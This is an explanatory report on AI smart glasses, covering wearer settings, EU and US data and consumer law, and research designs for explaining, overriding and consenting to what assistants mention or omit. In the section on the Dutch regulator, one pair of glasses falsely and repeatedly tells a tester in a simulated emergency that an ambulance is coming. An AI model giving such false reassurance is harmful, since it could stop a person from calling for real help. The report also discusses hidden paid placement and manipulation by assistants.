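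Meta offers the most settings, partly because it has sold AI glasses the longest and has had the most scandals. Its defaults favour the company, so wearers have to find those settings. Google's glasses have more protective rules but, as far as anyone can tell before they go on sale, fewer settings for the wearer to adjust. None of the three companies is known to let wearers correct a stored description they know is wrong. That may matter more than the training setting to the woman whose assistant recorded her umbrella as being at the wrong stall.

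### Whether a switch does what it promises

In October 2026, owners of Meta's glasses complained on online forums that the glasses had recorded conversations without their consent after a software update. According to Yildirim, Meta told Gizmodo that it had fixed the problem but didn't explain the cause. Owners could not have learned about this fault from a help page. Pogorelec likewise warns that tamper detection, face redaction and voice focus are what Google's glasses are "designed to" do, and recommends testing these features before taking the glasses into a room with sensitive material.

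Outsiders could test some of the promises. To check the redaction, a wearer could look at a friend who smiles or frowns depending on a coin toss, ask Gemini which it is, and repeat this ten times. Random guesses would all be right only about once in a thousand attempts (1/2 to the tenth power), so a perfect score would be strong evidence that the model had received the face unredacted. A bad score would be weaker evidence that the redaction works, because Gemini may refuse to describe people's faces.

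A technician could also measure how much data the glasses and phone transmit while the AI features are off. Encryption hides the contents but not the amount, and a picture takes up far more space than a sentence. This test could detect glasses that upload pictures when they shouldn't, but it would probably miss a short description, which Meta's September setting doesn't affect.

People outside a company have almost no way to check whether it keeps a picture out of training. A wearer would need an auditor with access to the company's storage, or a worker willing to talk to a journalist. People learned about the reviewers in Kenya from workers who talked to journalists.

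### Control over data and control over interpretation

Nearly all the settings that these companies document are controls over data. They determine whether a company may keep a picture or recording, who may look at it and what else the company may do with it. A control over interpretation would instead determine what the assistant looks for, which details it puts first and what it leaves out.

Wearers' control over their data is independent of their control over how the assistant interprets what it sees. If the woman at the market deletes her voice log, turns off the storage of visual data and refuses every other kind of sharing, the assistant will still describe the cheese stall in the same words. A different company might keep each picture for ten years but let her put allergy cards at the top of every description.

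Companies have good reasons to begin with controls over data. A stranger watching somebody undress is a concrete harm, a switch for storage has a clear meaning, and privacy law requires some of these controls. "Mention what matters to me" is much harder to turn into a setting, and wearers would probably not use a long menu of topics.

Companies could also point out that assistants which understand ordinary language already give wearers some control over interpretation, because wearers can say what they want. Blind users of Be My AI found asking a direct question the most natural method, and Meta's and Google's glasses both accept questions. But an instruction is of limited use if the assistant soon forgets it. In *Gen 1 Wayfarers Failing To Memorize Details*, a post on Meta's forum, adrian.699182 reported that his glasses used to remember facts and nicknames. Now, when he asks them to remember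 something, the assistant replies, "I will remember that for this conversation."

One owner lost the memory feature, perhaps because of a fault or a change to his model, and others may still have it. He noticed only because he tried to use it, and restarting the glasses and resetting them to factory settings didn't bring it back. Without it, a wearer with a nut allergy would have to remember to ask about allergy cards again at the start of every visit to the market, before she reached the cheese stall.

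## What the law gives wearers

A wearer whose glasses don't retain her instructions can complain to the maker or buy another pair. In the European Union, she can also demand a copy of the data the company holds about her under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Wearers have extensive rights over their data in Europe and fewer in the United States. Both places restrict hidden advertising, but wearers have almost no rights in either if an assistant leaves something out and nobody has paid for the omission.

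### Whether a description of a market is her data

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people access to their personal data, which the regulation defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to her, and it counted an examiner's comments as the candidate's personal data. The words "a cheese stall with several customers" are almost certainly the wearer's personal data, even though they describe a stall, because they are stored in her account, show where she was on Saturday and exist so that the assistant can answer her questions.

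The criterion the glasses use to decide what is important enough to describe is probably not the wearer's personal data. In *YS* (2014), the court held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not the applicant's personal data, although the facts about him were. By the same reasoning, a general instruction to mention shops before notices, which is the same for every customer, is not the wearer's data, although an entry in her profile such as "likes coffee" is.

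If the woman at the market asked for her data, the company would normally have a month to send the five stored descriptions, any pictures and recordings it had kept, and whatever it had inferred about her. It couldn't send the 1,680 frames that the trigger discarded, and the regulation's preamble says companies should not keep data just to answer possible requests. Her copy also must not harm "the rights and freedoms of others", so the company might blur the other customers. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Smart glasses* (2026) notes that wearers can often see data after an app has interpreted it but rarely get the raw sensor data, which makes the interpretation hard to check.

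Article 16, which is less well known and may be more useful, lets people have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. If the assistant wrongly records that a wearer left her umbrella at a cheese stall, she can demand a correction even if the glasses have no setting for one. She could also ask the company to add that she left it on a bench, but only if she already knew that.

### When a company must explain a choice

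For certain automated decisions, Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the data. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, but an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

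A wearer with this right might find out from the maker whether her glasses would still have mentioned the coffee stall if her profile hadn't listed coffee.

However, the right probably doesn't extend to most output from AI glasses. It is tied to Article 22, which covers decisions made without human involvement that have legal effects on a person or affect her "similarly significantly". The preamble's examples are refusing an online credit application and recruiting without human intervention. The court reads "decision" broadly, and held in *SCHUFA* (2023) that even a credit score counts if a lender relies on it heavily. Choosing which stall to mention might therefore be a decision, but its effect on the wearer is far too small. Leaving out an allergy card could put her in hospital, but she would still have to persuade a court that the system had made a decision about her and had not simply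 described a stall badly.

Even if Article 22 did apply, it wouldn't give wearers a practical way to override what the glasses select. It lets people refuse certain automated decisions, or have a person review them where the law allows automation. Those rights make sense for a loan decision, but no employee could review forty descriptions during a walk, and a wearer who refused all automated selection would have no assistant.

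### Between a feed and an assistant

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to giving people control over an importance criterion. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the "main parameters" of their recommender systems, which choose and rank what people see, and any options for changing them. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender that is "not based on profiling". If these rules covered the woman's glasses, the maker would have to explain that the glasses put shops before notices, and a big enough maker would also have to let her turn off personalised selection.

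The rules for online platforms in the EU's Digital Services Act probably don't cover the glasses. The act defines an online platform as a service that stores information and disseminates it to the public at a user's request. A social network does this with people's posts, but an assistant that describes a street to one wearer isn't disseminating anything to the public. If the assistant read out restaurant reviews from a map service, the act might cover the map service's ranking of the reviews, but not the assistant's decision to mention a restaurant.

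Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets transparency rules that have applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), voice assistants must tell people that they are interacting with an AI system. Recommender systems fall outside this duty because they don't usually interact with people directly, and the Commission points to the Digital Services Act for the rules on explaining their ranking. An assistant on glasses must therefore disclose that it is an AI, which buyers already know, but the Digital Services Act doesn't require its maker to disclose how it ranks things, because the assistant isn't a platform.

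Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can read. The guidelines exempt captions, as well as content that people consume immediately and nobody stores, if marking isn't technically feasible and people know that an AI produced it. Many remarks from glasses might qualify. In any case, a mark would show only that an AI wrote the description of the cheese stall, not that the description left out the allergy card.

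### What the wearer agrees to

The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. This is a demanding standard, but companies don't always need consent. If the wearer asks what a sign means, the company can argue that it has to process the picture to perform its contract with her. It can make the same argument about choosing what to mention, so it may never need her consent to how the assistant makes that choice.

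A separate European rule on privacy in electronic communications requires consent before a company stores or reads information on someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person requested. The G7 authorities confirm that the rule applies to smart glasses. They also repeat an old criticism that companies bundle consent for connected devices with general terms or make it a condition of using the product.

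*Eyes Wide Open?*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that Meta, in its dispute over the reviewers in Kenya, maintains that its privacy notice discloses that human review may occur. The notice may help Meta if a court asks whether the company hid the practice, but it is much weaker evidence that any particular wearer knew about it.

Article 25 requires companies to process, by default, only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This makes it hard to justify a setting that collects pictures for AI training until the owner objects. In guidelines on this article, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, wrote that people should have "the highest degree of autonomy possible" over the use of their data. A regulator might one day apply that principle to the criterion glasses use to decide what is important,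 but so far regulators have mostly used such principles to limit what companies collect and keep.

Wearers may soon have less control over whether companies train AI on their data. Soares (2026) reports in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* that EU governments want the GDPR to recognise a company's "legitimate interest" as a legal basis for such training. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object. The governments' version, which is not yet law, would remove that unconditional right, so companies could in some circumstances continue despite an objection.

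### The people in the picture

Bystanders have the same rights of access, correction and deletion as wearers, but they can use them only if they know that a pair of glasses has recorded them. Soares cites a study by HateAid, a German organisation that campaigns against digital violence, in which 61 per cent of adults did not recognise the light on Meta's glasses as a recording signal.

The GDPR doesn't apply to what a person does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Courts interpret this exemption narrowly. In *Ryneš* (2014), the Court of Justice held that a man's security camera fell outside it because the camera also filmed the public footpath in front of his house. The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) accepts that a wearer is exempt if she shares a photo only with family or friends, or uses the glasses for personal translation in a private context. If she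 posts the photo on a public account or wears the glasses for work, she becomes a "controller", someone legally responsible for the data processing.

A woman who asks about a sign in a crowded market falls somewhere between these examples. According to *Smart Glasses and the GDPR* (Krempl, 2026), Hamburg's data protection commissioner takes the strict view that wearers lose the exemption if they film uninvolved people or allow Meta to train its AI. If training is on by default, a wearer could lose the exemption by leaving a setting alone. She would then be responsible for the processing, even though she can't see or change the criterion it uses.

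The EDPB puts more responsibility on companies. A company that analyses a picture to answer a wearer's question about her surroundings may itself be a controller, even if she is exempt. It should not rely on her to meet its own duties, such as informing bystanders. Those duties cover processing as well as capture, so a company can't escape the GDPR by deleting each picture immediately. The G7 authorities describe a similar rule in Japan for billboards with cameras. If an operator estimates the age of passers-by from their faces to choose advertisements, it must disclose that purpose, even if it deletes the images at once.

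The Dutch data protection authority also considered the danger to wearers when it examined six models of AI camera glasses, and it advised people not to buy any for now, according to Hart van Nederland's *AP waarschuwt gebruikers voor gevaren van AI-camerabrillen* (2026). In a simulated emergency, a tester asked one pair for help with resuscitation, and it repeatedly answered that an ambulance was on its way. No ambulance was coming, so a wearer who believed the answer might not have called one.

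### The ban on manipulation

The AI Act bans systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the techniques seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause "significant harm".

This ban has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The EU first amended the act in July 2026, and the changes took effect on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They delayed the rules for high-risk systems but left the ban on manipulation in place. From 2 December, they also banned AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act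 Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Companies that break the new bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Few choices by an assistant would meet every part of the test. A cue that showed a different image to each of the wearer's eyes might be subliminal, but if it led her to buy a three-euro coffee, the harm would hardly be significant. A system that read a buyer's face to talk him into an expensive car would be more likely to meet the test. Rosenberg would ban such feedback loops whether or not anyone could prove harm. If an assistant leaves out a stall because of a quirk in its model's training, nobody has used a technique on the wearer, so the test would not be met.

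Article 50 would at least require some companies to disclose that they are reading the wearer's emotions. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* gives the example of a wearable that infers mood, whose professional users must inform the people exposed to it. A wearer who uses her own glasses to see which customers look annoyed has no such duty, because the act exempts personal, non-professional use.

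### American rules

The United States has no federal law like the GDPR. Its main general protection is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats an omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions. The agency can therefore act when a company breaks a privacy promise or conceals who looks at customers' pictures. Individuals can't sue under Section 5, but many states have similar laws that let them sue. Plaintiffs in a California class action say that Meta broke federal and state laws by not disclosing that contractors would review videos from its glasses.

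California also lets people see, correct and delete much of the data that larger companies hold about them, including inferences. From January 2027, companies there will have to explain, on request, certain "significant" automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. The rules exclude advertising. A Californian wearer who wanted to know why her glasses mentioned a stall would therefore face much the same obstacle as a European relying on Article 22.

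Other state laws mainly protect people from being recorded or identified. Illinois requires a private entity to get a written release before collecting someone's voiceprint or a scan of their face, and people can sue if it doesn't. Texas has a similar law, but only its attorney general can enforce it. Federal law generally allows recording a conversation if one participant consents, but California and several other states require everyone's consent for confidential conversations. In those states, a wearer who copied Mann's five-minute loop with sound might break the law during a private conversation, even if she never saved it. These laws limit her ability to make the glasses record when they otherwise wouldn't, and they don't help her find out how the glasses summarise.

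### The stall that paid

Suppose the glasses again mention only one of four equally close coffee stalls, but this time its owner has paid for the mention.

A maker that doesn't disclose the payment is probably breaking the law in both the EU and the United States. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats hiding the commercial purpose of a message as a misleading omission if this is likely to affect what the average consumer buys. It also bans undisclosed paid placement in online search results, even without proof of that effect. In the United States, FTC staff told search companies in 2013 that if they deliver results by voice, they should also disclose paid results by voice, clearly enough for an ordinary listener to understand.

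| What happens | In the EU | In the United States | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses mention the paid stall unprompted and don't disclose the payment | Misleading omission | Deceptive practice | Very little, but the wearer can't see the payment |
| She asks for coffee, and they name the paid stall without disclosing the payment | Ban on hidden paid search results | Deceptive practice | Whether one spoken answer counts as "search results" in the EU |
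| They announce that the stall is sponsored and leave out the other three | She can stop the use of her data for direct marketing | State opt-outs, which often don't cover a company's use of its own data | The omission of the other stalls |
| Nobody paid, and the model leaves out three stalls | Access to her stored data | Access in California and some other states | The omission and the criterion behind it |

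Article 21 of the GDPR gives the wearer an unusually strong right to stop direct marketing. She doesn't have to give a reason, and the company has no defence. But the right only stops the company from using her personal data for marketing, so the company could still promote a stall to everyone who walked past.

If she asked for coffee, she would have one more right in Europe. Under the directive, services that let consumers search for products from different sellers must give general information about the main parameters behind the ranking. The directive defines ranking as the prominence given to products "irrespective of the technological means used", so a spoken list could qualify. This may be the closest current law comes to a right to inspect the assistant's criterion. But it doesn't apply to search engines, which have separate rules, or to remarks the wearer didn't request. It also covers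 only products, so it wouldn't help her find out why the glasses ignored a notice about closing time.

In the last two rows of the table, the glasses give no false information and hide no payment. The law generally treats an assistant like a guidebook, which can leave out a café without wronging its readers.

### Whether choice and general law are enough

Some people think this is right. Bitkom's *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026), a guide from Germany's digital industry association, argues for public education and better product design instead of bans. It points out that phones, cars and household robots have cameras and microphones too, so the important questions aren't specific to glasses. Soares reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president, has acknowledged the need for safeguards but is confident in the existing EU rules.

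The case for general law is strongest where something has clearly gone wrong. Hidden advertising is illegal whether it appears on a screen or comes from a speaker near the ear. German consumer groups have used ordinary consumer law to sue Ray-Ban for not telling buyers that wearing the glasses in public can breach privacy law. An EU product liability directive that covers software is due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, a wearer injured because her glasses described an ambulance that wasn't there might get compensation without proving negligence.

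There is also good reason not to let the state decide what an assistant should mention. Activists sued the Chinese search engine Baidu for leaving their pro-democracy writings out of its results. In 2014, a federal judge in New York dismissed the case, holding that the American constitution protects a search engine's choice of results as speech. Courts haven't settled whether the same protection covers sentences that a model generates, but a law that forced glasses to mention every coffee stall would be open to a similar challenge. The constant interruptions would also make the glasses unbearable to use.

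Consumer choice is a weaker safeguard. Buyers can't compare what two assistants leave out the way they can compare prices or battery life. It took a test by the Dutch regulator to discover the false ambulance, and the regulator didn't name the model because it had examined only a sample, so shoppers who wanted to avoid that pair couldn't find out which one it was. Omissions are even harder to discover, and regulators and courts have little reason to look for those that break no law.

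Lawmakers could require makers to explain how their glasses choose what to mention, without dictating those choices. The EU already requires social networks to explain how they select content, so extending Article 27 of the Digital Services Act to assistants would be a fairly small change. But some makers could honestly say only that a model learned what to mention from millions of examples, which would tell a woman with a nut allergy almost nothing about whether her glasses will read out an allergy warning.

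## Design proposals for inspection, override and consent

A maker that can't explain its learned criterion in general could still explain a particular remark when the wearer hears it, and give her a way to change it. Researchers have built several systems that do part of this and usually tested them on about two dozen people or fewer, in sessions of up to two hours. Other proposals have not been built.

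### Explanations on request

*XAIR* (Xu, Todi and colleagues, 2023) is a framework to help designers decide when augmented reality glasses should explain an AI's output, what they should explain and how. The team, mostly from Meta, based it on earlier research, a survey of 506 people and workshops with 12 experts.

An explanation should always be available, but by default the glasses should show it only when the wearer asks. They should show one unprompted only if she has attention to spare and the output surprises her, she is unfamiliar with it, or the model's confidence is low. In the survey, 89.7 per cent of people wanted explanations, but only 13.8 per cent wanted them all the time.

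The framework lists seven kinds of explanation. They cover what data went in and what came out, why the system did or didn't do something, how it works overall, how certain it is, what similar cases look like, what would happen if the input changed, and how to get a different result. The default is a short "why" explanation.

The explanation should come through the same channel as the output, so glasses that speak their output should also speak the explanation, unless the wearer is already listening to something else.

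Xu and colleagues built one such system on a headset that recommended recipes from food on a shelf, and 12 people tried it. In one of the two tests, the researchers made the system mistake steak for salmon, and it explained itself without being asked. Participants strongly preferred the version with explanations and rated it as transparent and trustworthy. The other version gave no explanations, so the test can't show which kind of explanation works best. The researchers had also written the rule for ranking recipes themselves, so the system could state the real reason for a recommendation, whereas a vision-language model's stated reason may have had no effect on its choice.

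A wearer who wants control benefits most from explanations of what would happen if the input changed and how to get a different result. XAIR recommends these only for people who know a lot about AI. For everyone else, it recommends the four kinds that survey respondents most often called useful. However, the survey asked about recommendations for music, podcasts, recipes and spices, where a bad suggestion does little harm. A woman with a nut allergy needs no technical knowledge to understand "If you add nuts to your profile, I will read out allergy cards."

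An explanation could combine inspection with an override by naming the cue that changed the assistant's behaviour and letting the wearer disable it. The glasses might tell her that they mentioned a stall because she slowed down, and offer to ignore her walking speed. The cue is easy to identify accurately when the assistant follows a fixed rule, such as ProAgent's steadiness check. For a learned score, the system would have to rerun the model without the cue to check its effect, which would roughly double the computing. Disabling the cue might also change little, because someone who slows down near a stall probably looks at it for longer too.

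### A record of what the camera missed

XAIR's explanations accompany an output, but the glasses produced no output about the handwritten notice at the market. A wearer would have to know the notice was there before she could ask why the glasses left it out.

The glasses could instead keep a short record of each frame they dropped, with the time, the camera's direction and the stage that discarded it. At 12 bytes per frame, the records for all 1,800 frames would take about 22 kilobytes, far less than one photograph, and they would show no faces. When the wearer asked about her umbrella, the assistant could tell her that it had no pictures from the four minutes she spent near the benches, so she would know where to look. A record of what the camera had covered would also have helped the blind participant who was searching for a watch.

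Such a record could also give false reassurance. It would show the picture of the cheese stall as covered, even though the model's description left out the allergy card.

### Saying what the glasses have selected

Glasses without a display can't show the wearer which object the system has selected, so *Gazeify Then Voiceify* (Zhang, Todi and colleagues, 2026) has the system describe it aloud. The wearer looks at something and pinches her fingers or presses a button. The system works out which object she was looking at, and a vision-language model describes it, for example as a red cup to the left of a book. If that is wrong, she can correct it in her own words.

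Twenty-three people tried this in a room furnished like a coffee shop, using a headset in place of glasses. The first selection was right in 53 per cent of 828 trials. Participants then tried to correct 409 selections and ended with the right object in 58.4 per cent of cases. These successes include 62 selections that were right from the start but were rejected by participants after they heard the description. Participants fixed 177 (54 per cent) of the 328 real errors they tried to correct. The team's counts imply that they also accepted about 64 wrong selections, roughly a sixth of all the errors, though the researchers had asked them to check every selection.

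Some descriptions concealed selection mistakes. The system might say "a snack bag" even if it had selected only the logo on the bag. Corrections most often failed because the software hadn't detected the target at all, so no wording could have selected it. Corrections were also slow. Participants waited more than four seconds to hear what the system had selected. If they objected, finding the alternatives took 8.7 seconds and switching to one of them took another 5.3. Three people found the descriptions unnecessary when the object was obvious. Participants still gave the system a good usability score of 73.7 out of 100.

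Correcting a specific statement is easier than thinking of a good prompt, which blind users of Be My AI seldom tried to do. But this override only lets the wearer correct which object they mean. The assistant can identify the cheese stall correctly and still leave out the allergy card.

### Choosing from what the model offers

*GazeNoter* (Tsai, Chiu and Wang, 2024) lets the wearer choose what goes into her notes. While somebody speaks, a language model extracts up to four keywords from the latest sentence and shows them in a headset. The wearer selects keywords by looking at them and pressing a button on a ring. The model then writes three possible sentences, and she keeps one. If none of the keywords is right, she can ask for related ones, so her note can include an idea that the speaker never mentioned.

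Twelve people used GazeNoter to take notes on recorded talks, and a model wrote the same number of notes from the whole transcript. Participants found that the notes they had chosen matched their intentions better and were better reminders, but the two sets didn't differ significantly in quality. A summary can therefore be well written and still miss what its reader cares about. Part of the chosen notes' advantage may come from familiarity, since people easily recognise notes they have just made. Two participants said the model's notes included things they had missed.

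Wearers can still choose only from the model's suggestions, and two participants heard words they wanted to note that weren't among them. Choosing also became harder under time pressure. When another 12 people used GazeNoter in walking meetings, 63 per cent of their notes were full sentences, compared with 78 per cent among people who sat through talks. More of the walkers' notes contained only keywords, and these took about five or six seconds each.

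*PANDALens* (Cai, Janaka and colleagues, 2024), a travel-writing assistant for smart glasses, leaves more of the choice to the system. It uses travellers' behaviour and surroundings to confirm their interests, and a language model to turn these observations into a story. Compared with a smartphone alternative, it improved the writing and people's enjoyment of the trip while reducing their effort. It saves effort partly by inferring interest, and these inferences can be wrong, for example when a traveller looks at a fountain for a long time because her friend is standing beside it.

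An assistant that infers what interests the wearer could play a quiet tone before speaking, and stay silent if she ignored it. This would keep it from talking over a conversation. But she couldn't tell from the tone whether she was about to miss a coffee stall or an allergy warning.

*Satori* (Li, Turakhia and colleagues, 2024) infers even more about its user. This augmented reality assistant, built with advice from 12 experts, models what the user knows (such as where an object is), what she wants to achieve and what she means to do next. If such an assistant wrongly inferred that a cook knew where the scales were, it might not help her find them, and she wouldn't know why. It could ask her to confirm each inference, but with three inferences per step, a ten-step recipe would produce 30 questions.

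Wearers could also adjust how readily the assistant speaks during an activity. Yuan and colleagues warn that more proactive help can interrupt people, expose sensitive context or act on uncertain intent, and they count regulating assistance as part of interaction design. AiGet could offer a simple dial that changes the cut-off in its formula. At the present cut-off of 2, four of the 16 possible combinations of marks lead to a remark. With a cut-off of 1, seven would, and with a cut-off of 3, only one would. The wearer could choose 3 for a busy road and 1 for a museum. However, the dial would change only how much she heard, and at all three settings AiGet would still leave out an allergy card she had already seen.

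### Marks that developers can't remove

*Policy and Practice Recommendations for Augmented and Mixed Reality*, by Colburn, Macpherson and colleagues, recommends that devices highlight virtual content by default and let users, but not developers, turn the highlighting off. The report came out of a University of Glasgow research project on the ethics of augmented reality, which ran from 2021 to 2023 and had contributions from more than 50 experts (University of Glasgow, *Guiding the Augmented Reality Revolution*, 2024).

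Colburn and colleagues base their argument on autonomy, which they understand as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. If a device diverts a person's attention without her knowledge, she may form preferences she wouldn't otherwise have had, whether or not anyone intended it. Yet a ban on realistic virtual objects would also restrict autonomy, because some people want them for art, games or training. Colburn and colleagues therefore leave the exception to the user. They would build the highlighting into firmware, the basic software that runs a device, to make it harder for developers to get around.

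This would work well against a third-party app that tried to hide an advertisement. It would do less to restrain a company that controls both the firmware and the assistant, unless a regulator enforced the rule, which the report allows for. Highlighting is also less useful for speech, since wearers already know the voice is artificial, but they may not know whether the glasses are reading a sign word for word or giving the model's opinion. Two different voices could make that clear.

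The report also recommends that users be able to find out who curated the virtual content they see and access the profiles that determine it. These recommendations would help more with glasses that have only speakers. The woman at the market could learn that her profile listed coffee and that a map company had supplied the list of stalls. The recommendations came from workshops and a conference, and nobody has yet shown that wearers would use such information.

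In the position paper *Do We Need Responsible XR?*, McGill, O'Hagan and colleagues (2025) ask whether individual design rules are enough. They suggest that researchers may need a shared idea of Responsible XR (extended reality, a general term for virtual and augmented reality), similar to Responsible AI. In one of their scenarios, people who can't afford advanced glasses accept a subsidised pair, and the company paying the subsidy recovers its money through their data and through influence over what they see and do. A person in that position might have every setting in this section and still be unable to refuse the terms.

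AI glasses are available for a few hundred dollars, so the gap between rich and poor wearers is smaller than the paper warned of when it cited a projected price of $10,000 for Meta's Orion. A subsidy in return for influence remains plausible, since advertising already pays for many online services. But the paper doesn't define Responsible XR or test any safeguard. It suggests perceptual rights as one possible limit, and raises the possibility that ethics statements would be lip service and that published scenarios could help manipulators.

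### When to ask for consent

A system could ask for consent during setup, when a new situation arises, through a control that is always within reach, or in a later review. During setup, the wearer hasn't yet seen what the glasses do. A question when she enters a clinic is more specific, but it interrupts her. She can press a pause button at any moment, provided she remembers that the glasses are on. An evening review lets her withdraw consent to keeping a picture, but it can't undo the picture's upload to a data centre. The four work best in combination. For example, she could forbid storage during setup, allow it for one shopping trip and check what was stored that evening.

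In *The Pen*, Tussa and Heredia (2026) question whether an assistant needs to be available all the time. Their device looks like a pen, sits behind the ear and contains a camera, microphone and speaker. Users put it on for a task, press it to take a picture or hold it down to ask a question, and take it off afterwards. Six people tried it for 12 to 30 minutes while studying or working at a whiteboard.

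All the participants felt that taking the device off clearly ended a session. Putting it on marked the start less clearly, and one person felt that a session had started only after pressing the button. Participants felt more in control because they chose when to use the device, but asking for help took effort, especially when they had to retake a picture. They were also interested in more proactive help, which conflicts with having the assistant wait for a button press. Because the study had only six participants and short sessions, it is better evidence of how this design could work than of how well it would work.

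Taking off glasses with prescription lenses is a poor way to turn off their sensors, because the wearer needs the glasses to see. She would need a separate control that disconnected the camera and microphones, and a recognisable signal to show others that they were off.

Colburn and colleagues doubt that asking for explicit consent each time can work at the scale of augmented reality, particularly for bystanders. They recommend still asking where people have a realistic alternative, and studying other models of consent where they don't. Their example is satellite navigation, which estimates traffic from many drivers' locations, apparently without much objection. People who know about such a practice and still take part might count as giving tacit consent.

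The comparison is weaker for the market. A driver's speed reveals less than a face does, and customers get nothing from appearing in somebody else's description of a cheese stall. They also need to buy food, so going to the market is poor evidence of consent. The report suggests wearable tags that signal whether a person has opted in to data capture. The glasses would have to process a person's image to find a visual tag. A radio tag would avoid this, but everyone who wanted privacy would have to carry one.

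Glasses could blur all faces by default, as Google does for questions to Gemini. Blurring them on the glasses before sending a picture would use energy. A battery of 250 milliampere-hours at 3.8 volts holds about 3,400 joules. If finding and blurring the faces in a frame used half a joule (an invented figure), blurring the 40 frames that the model described would use 0.6 per cent of the battery, and blurring all 1,800 would use 26 per cent. It would therefore make sense to blur only pictures about to leave the glasses, though any that were analysed on the glasses and discarded would still contain faces.

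### What each question costs

The glasses could ask the woman at the market to approve each of the 40 descriptions, ask her only about the five they were going to store, or read her those five at the end. Suppose a description takes 12 seconds to hear and an answer takes five seconds, about as long as a quick note in GazeNoter.

| When the glasses ask | Cost to the wearer | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
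|---|---|---|---|
| After each of the 40 descriptions | 11 minutes 20 seconds, with an interruption every 45 seconds | The accuracy of everything the model wrote, before any of it enters memory | People in pictures that the glasses have already sent |
| Before storing each of the five memories | 1 minute 25 seconds, with an interruption about every six minutes | Later answers, which would otherwise repeat a false memory | The umbrella on the bench, which isn't among the five |
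| Once at the end, for all five together | 1 minute 5 seconds, after the walk | Her attention during the walk, and her chance to delete or add something | Anything she did because of a wrong remark |

None of these would recover the notice about early closing, which never reached the model. To protect bystanders, the glasses would have to ask the wearer before sending each picture. At five seconds a question, that would take 3 minutes 20 seconds, and the wearer would be answering on behalf of other people. A fixed rule, such as blurring, is better suited to protecting bystanders.

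XAIR offers a way to decide when a question is worthwhile. Xu and colleagues argue that a system with low confidence should ask, because the expected cost of a mistake is then higher than the cost of asking. In symbols, the glasses should ask if

*p* × *C* > *c*

where *p* is the probability of a mistake, *C* is what it would cost the wearer and *c* is the cost of the question. Suppose that a question costs 17 seconds and a false memory of the umbrella would cost her a 20-minute search. The glasses should then ask if the chance of a mistake is above 1.4 per cent. A misleading remark about coffee might cost her only 20 seconds, in which case they should ask only if they are more than 85 per cent likely to be wrong. At that point, it would be better to say nothing.

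This favours asking the wearer to confirm what the glasses store over asking about what they say. Zhang and colleagues propose a scale that runs from capture, through perception and assistance, to stored information, action and control of robots. On that scale, the same reasoning suggests that confirmation is most useful from stored information onwards. But a model that is confidently wrong will never trigger a request for confirmation. Whoever sets *C* also decides how much weight the glasses give to a missed allergy card, so the wearer should be able to set it for the things that could hurt her.

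People may also stop paying attention to questions that are nearly always routine. Suppose that a tenth of the descriptions are wrong. If the wearer is asked five questions and listens carefully to 90 per cent of them, an average of 0.05 errors will get into her five memories. If she is asked 40 questions and listens carefully to only 30 per cent, the average rises to 0.35, assuming that the five memories are typical of the 40 descriptions. With these invented percentages, asking eight times as often leaves seven times as many errors in memory.

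She would also have said yes to each of those errors, and a company could cite her answers as evidence of consent. None of the tests described here lasted long enough to show how quickly wearers would reach that point. A designer could keep the questions rare by asking the wearer about only five of the 40 descriptions, chosen at random. She would learn roughly how reliable the assistant was but would miss most individual mistakes.

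### When the log becomes the problem

Several of these designs give wearers more control by keeping more data. GazeNoter stores the transcript behind each note so its user can check the context later. In the walking meetings, that transcript could include the other person's words. Only two of the 12 people in the study of recorded talks opened any transcripts.

A log of why the glasses mentioned things would also reveal a lot about the wearer, since it might record what she looked at, for how long and what the assistant inferred. McGill and colleagues warn that such data could expose someone's aversions or sexual preferences. Even the record of dropped frames, which contains no images, would show when she was out and which way she was facing. If it also stored her location, it would show where she went during the day.

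Deleting the log after a week would limit the damage and still leave enough time to find out where the umbrella went. But she would need at least four weeks of records to discover that the glasses had mentioned the same coffee stall on five Saturdays in a row and ignored three others, and those records would have to include the ignored stalls. She could keep them encrypted on her own phone, out of the maker's reach, but anyone who knew her passcode could still read them.
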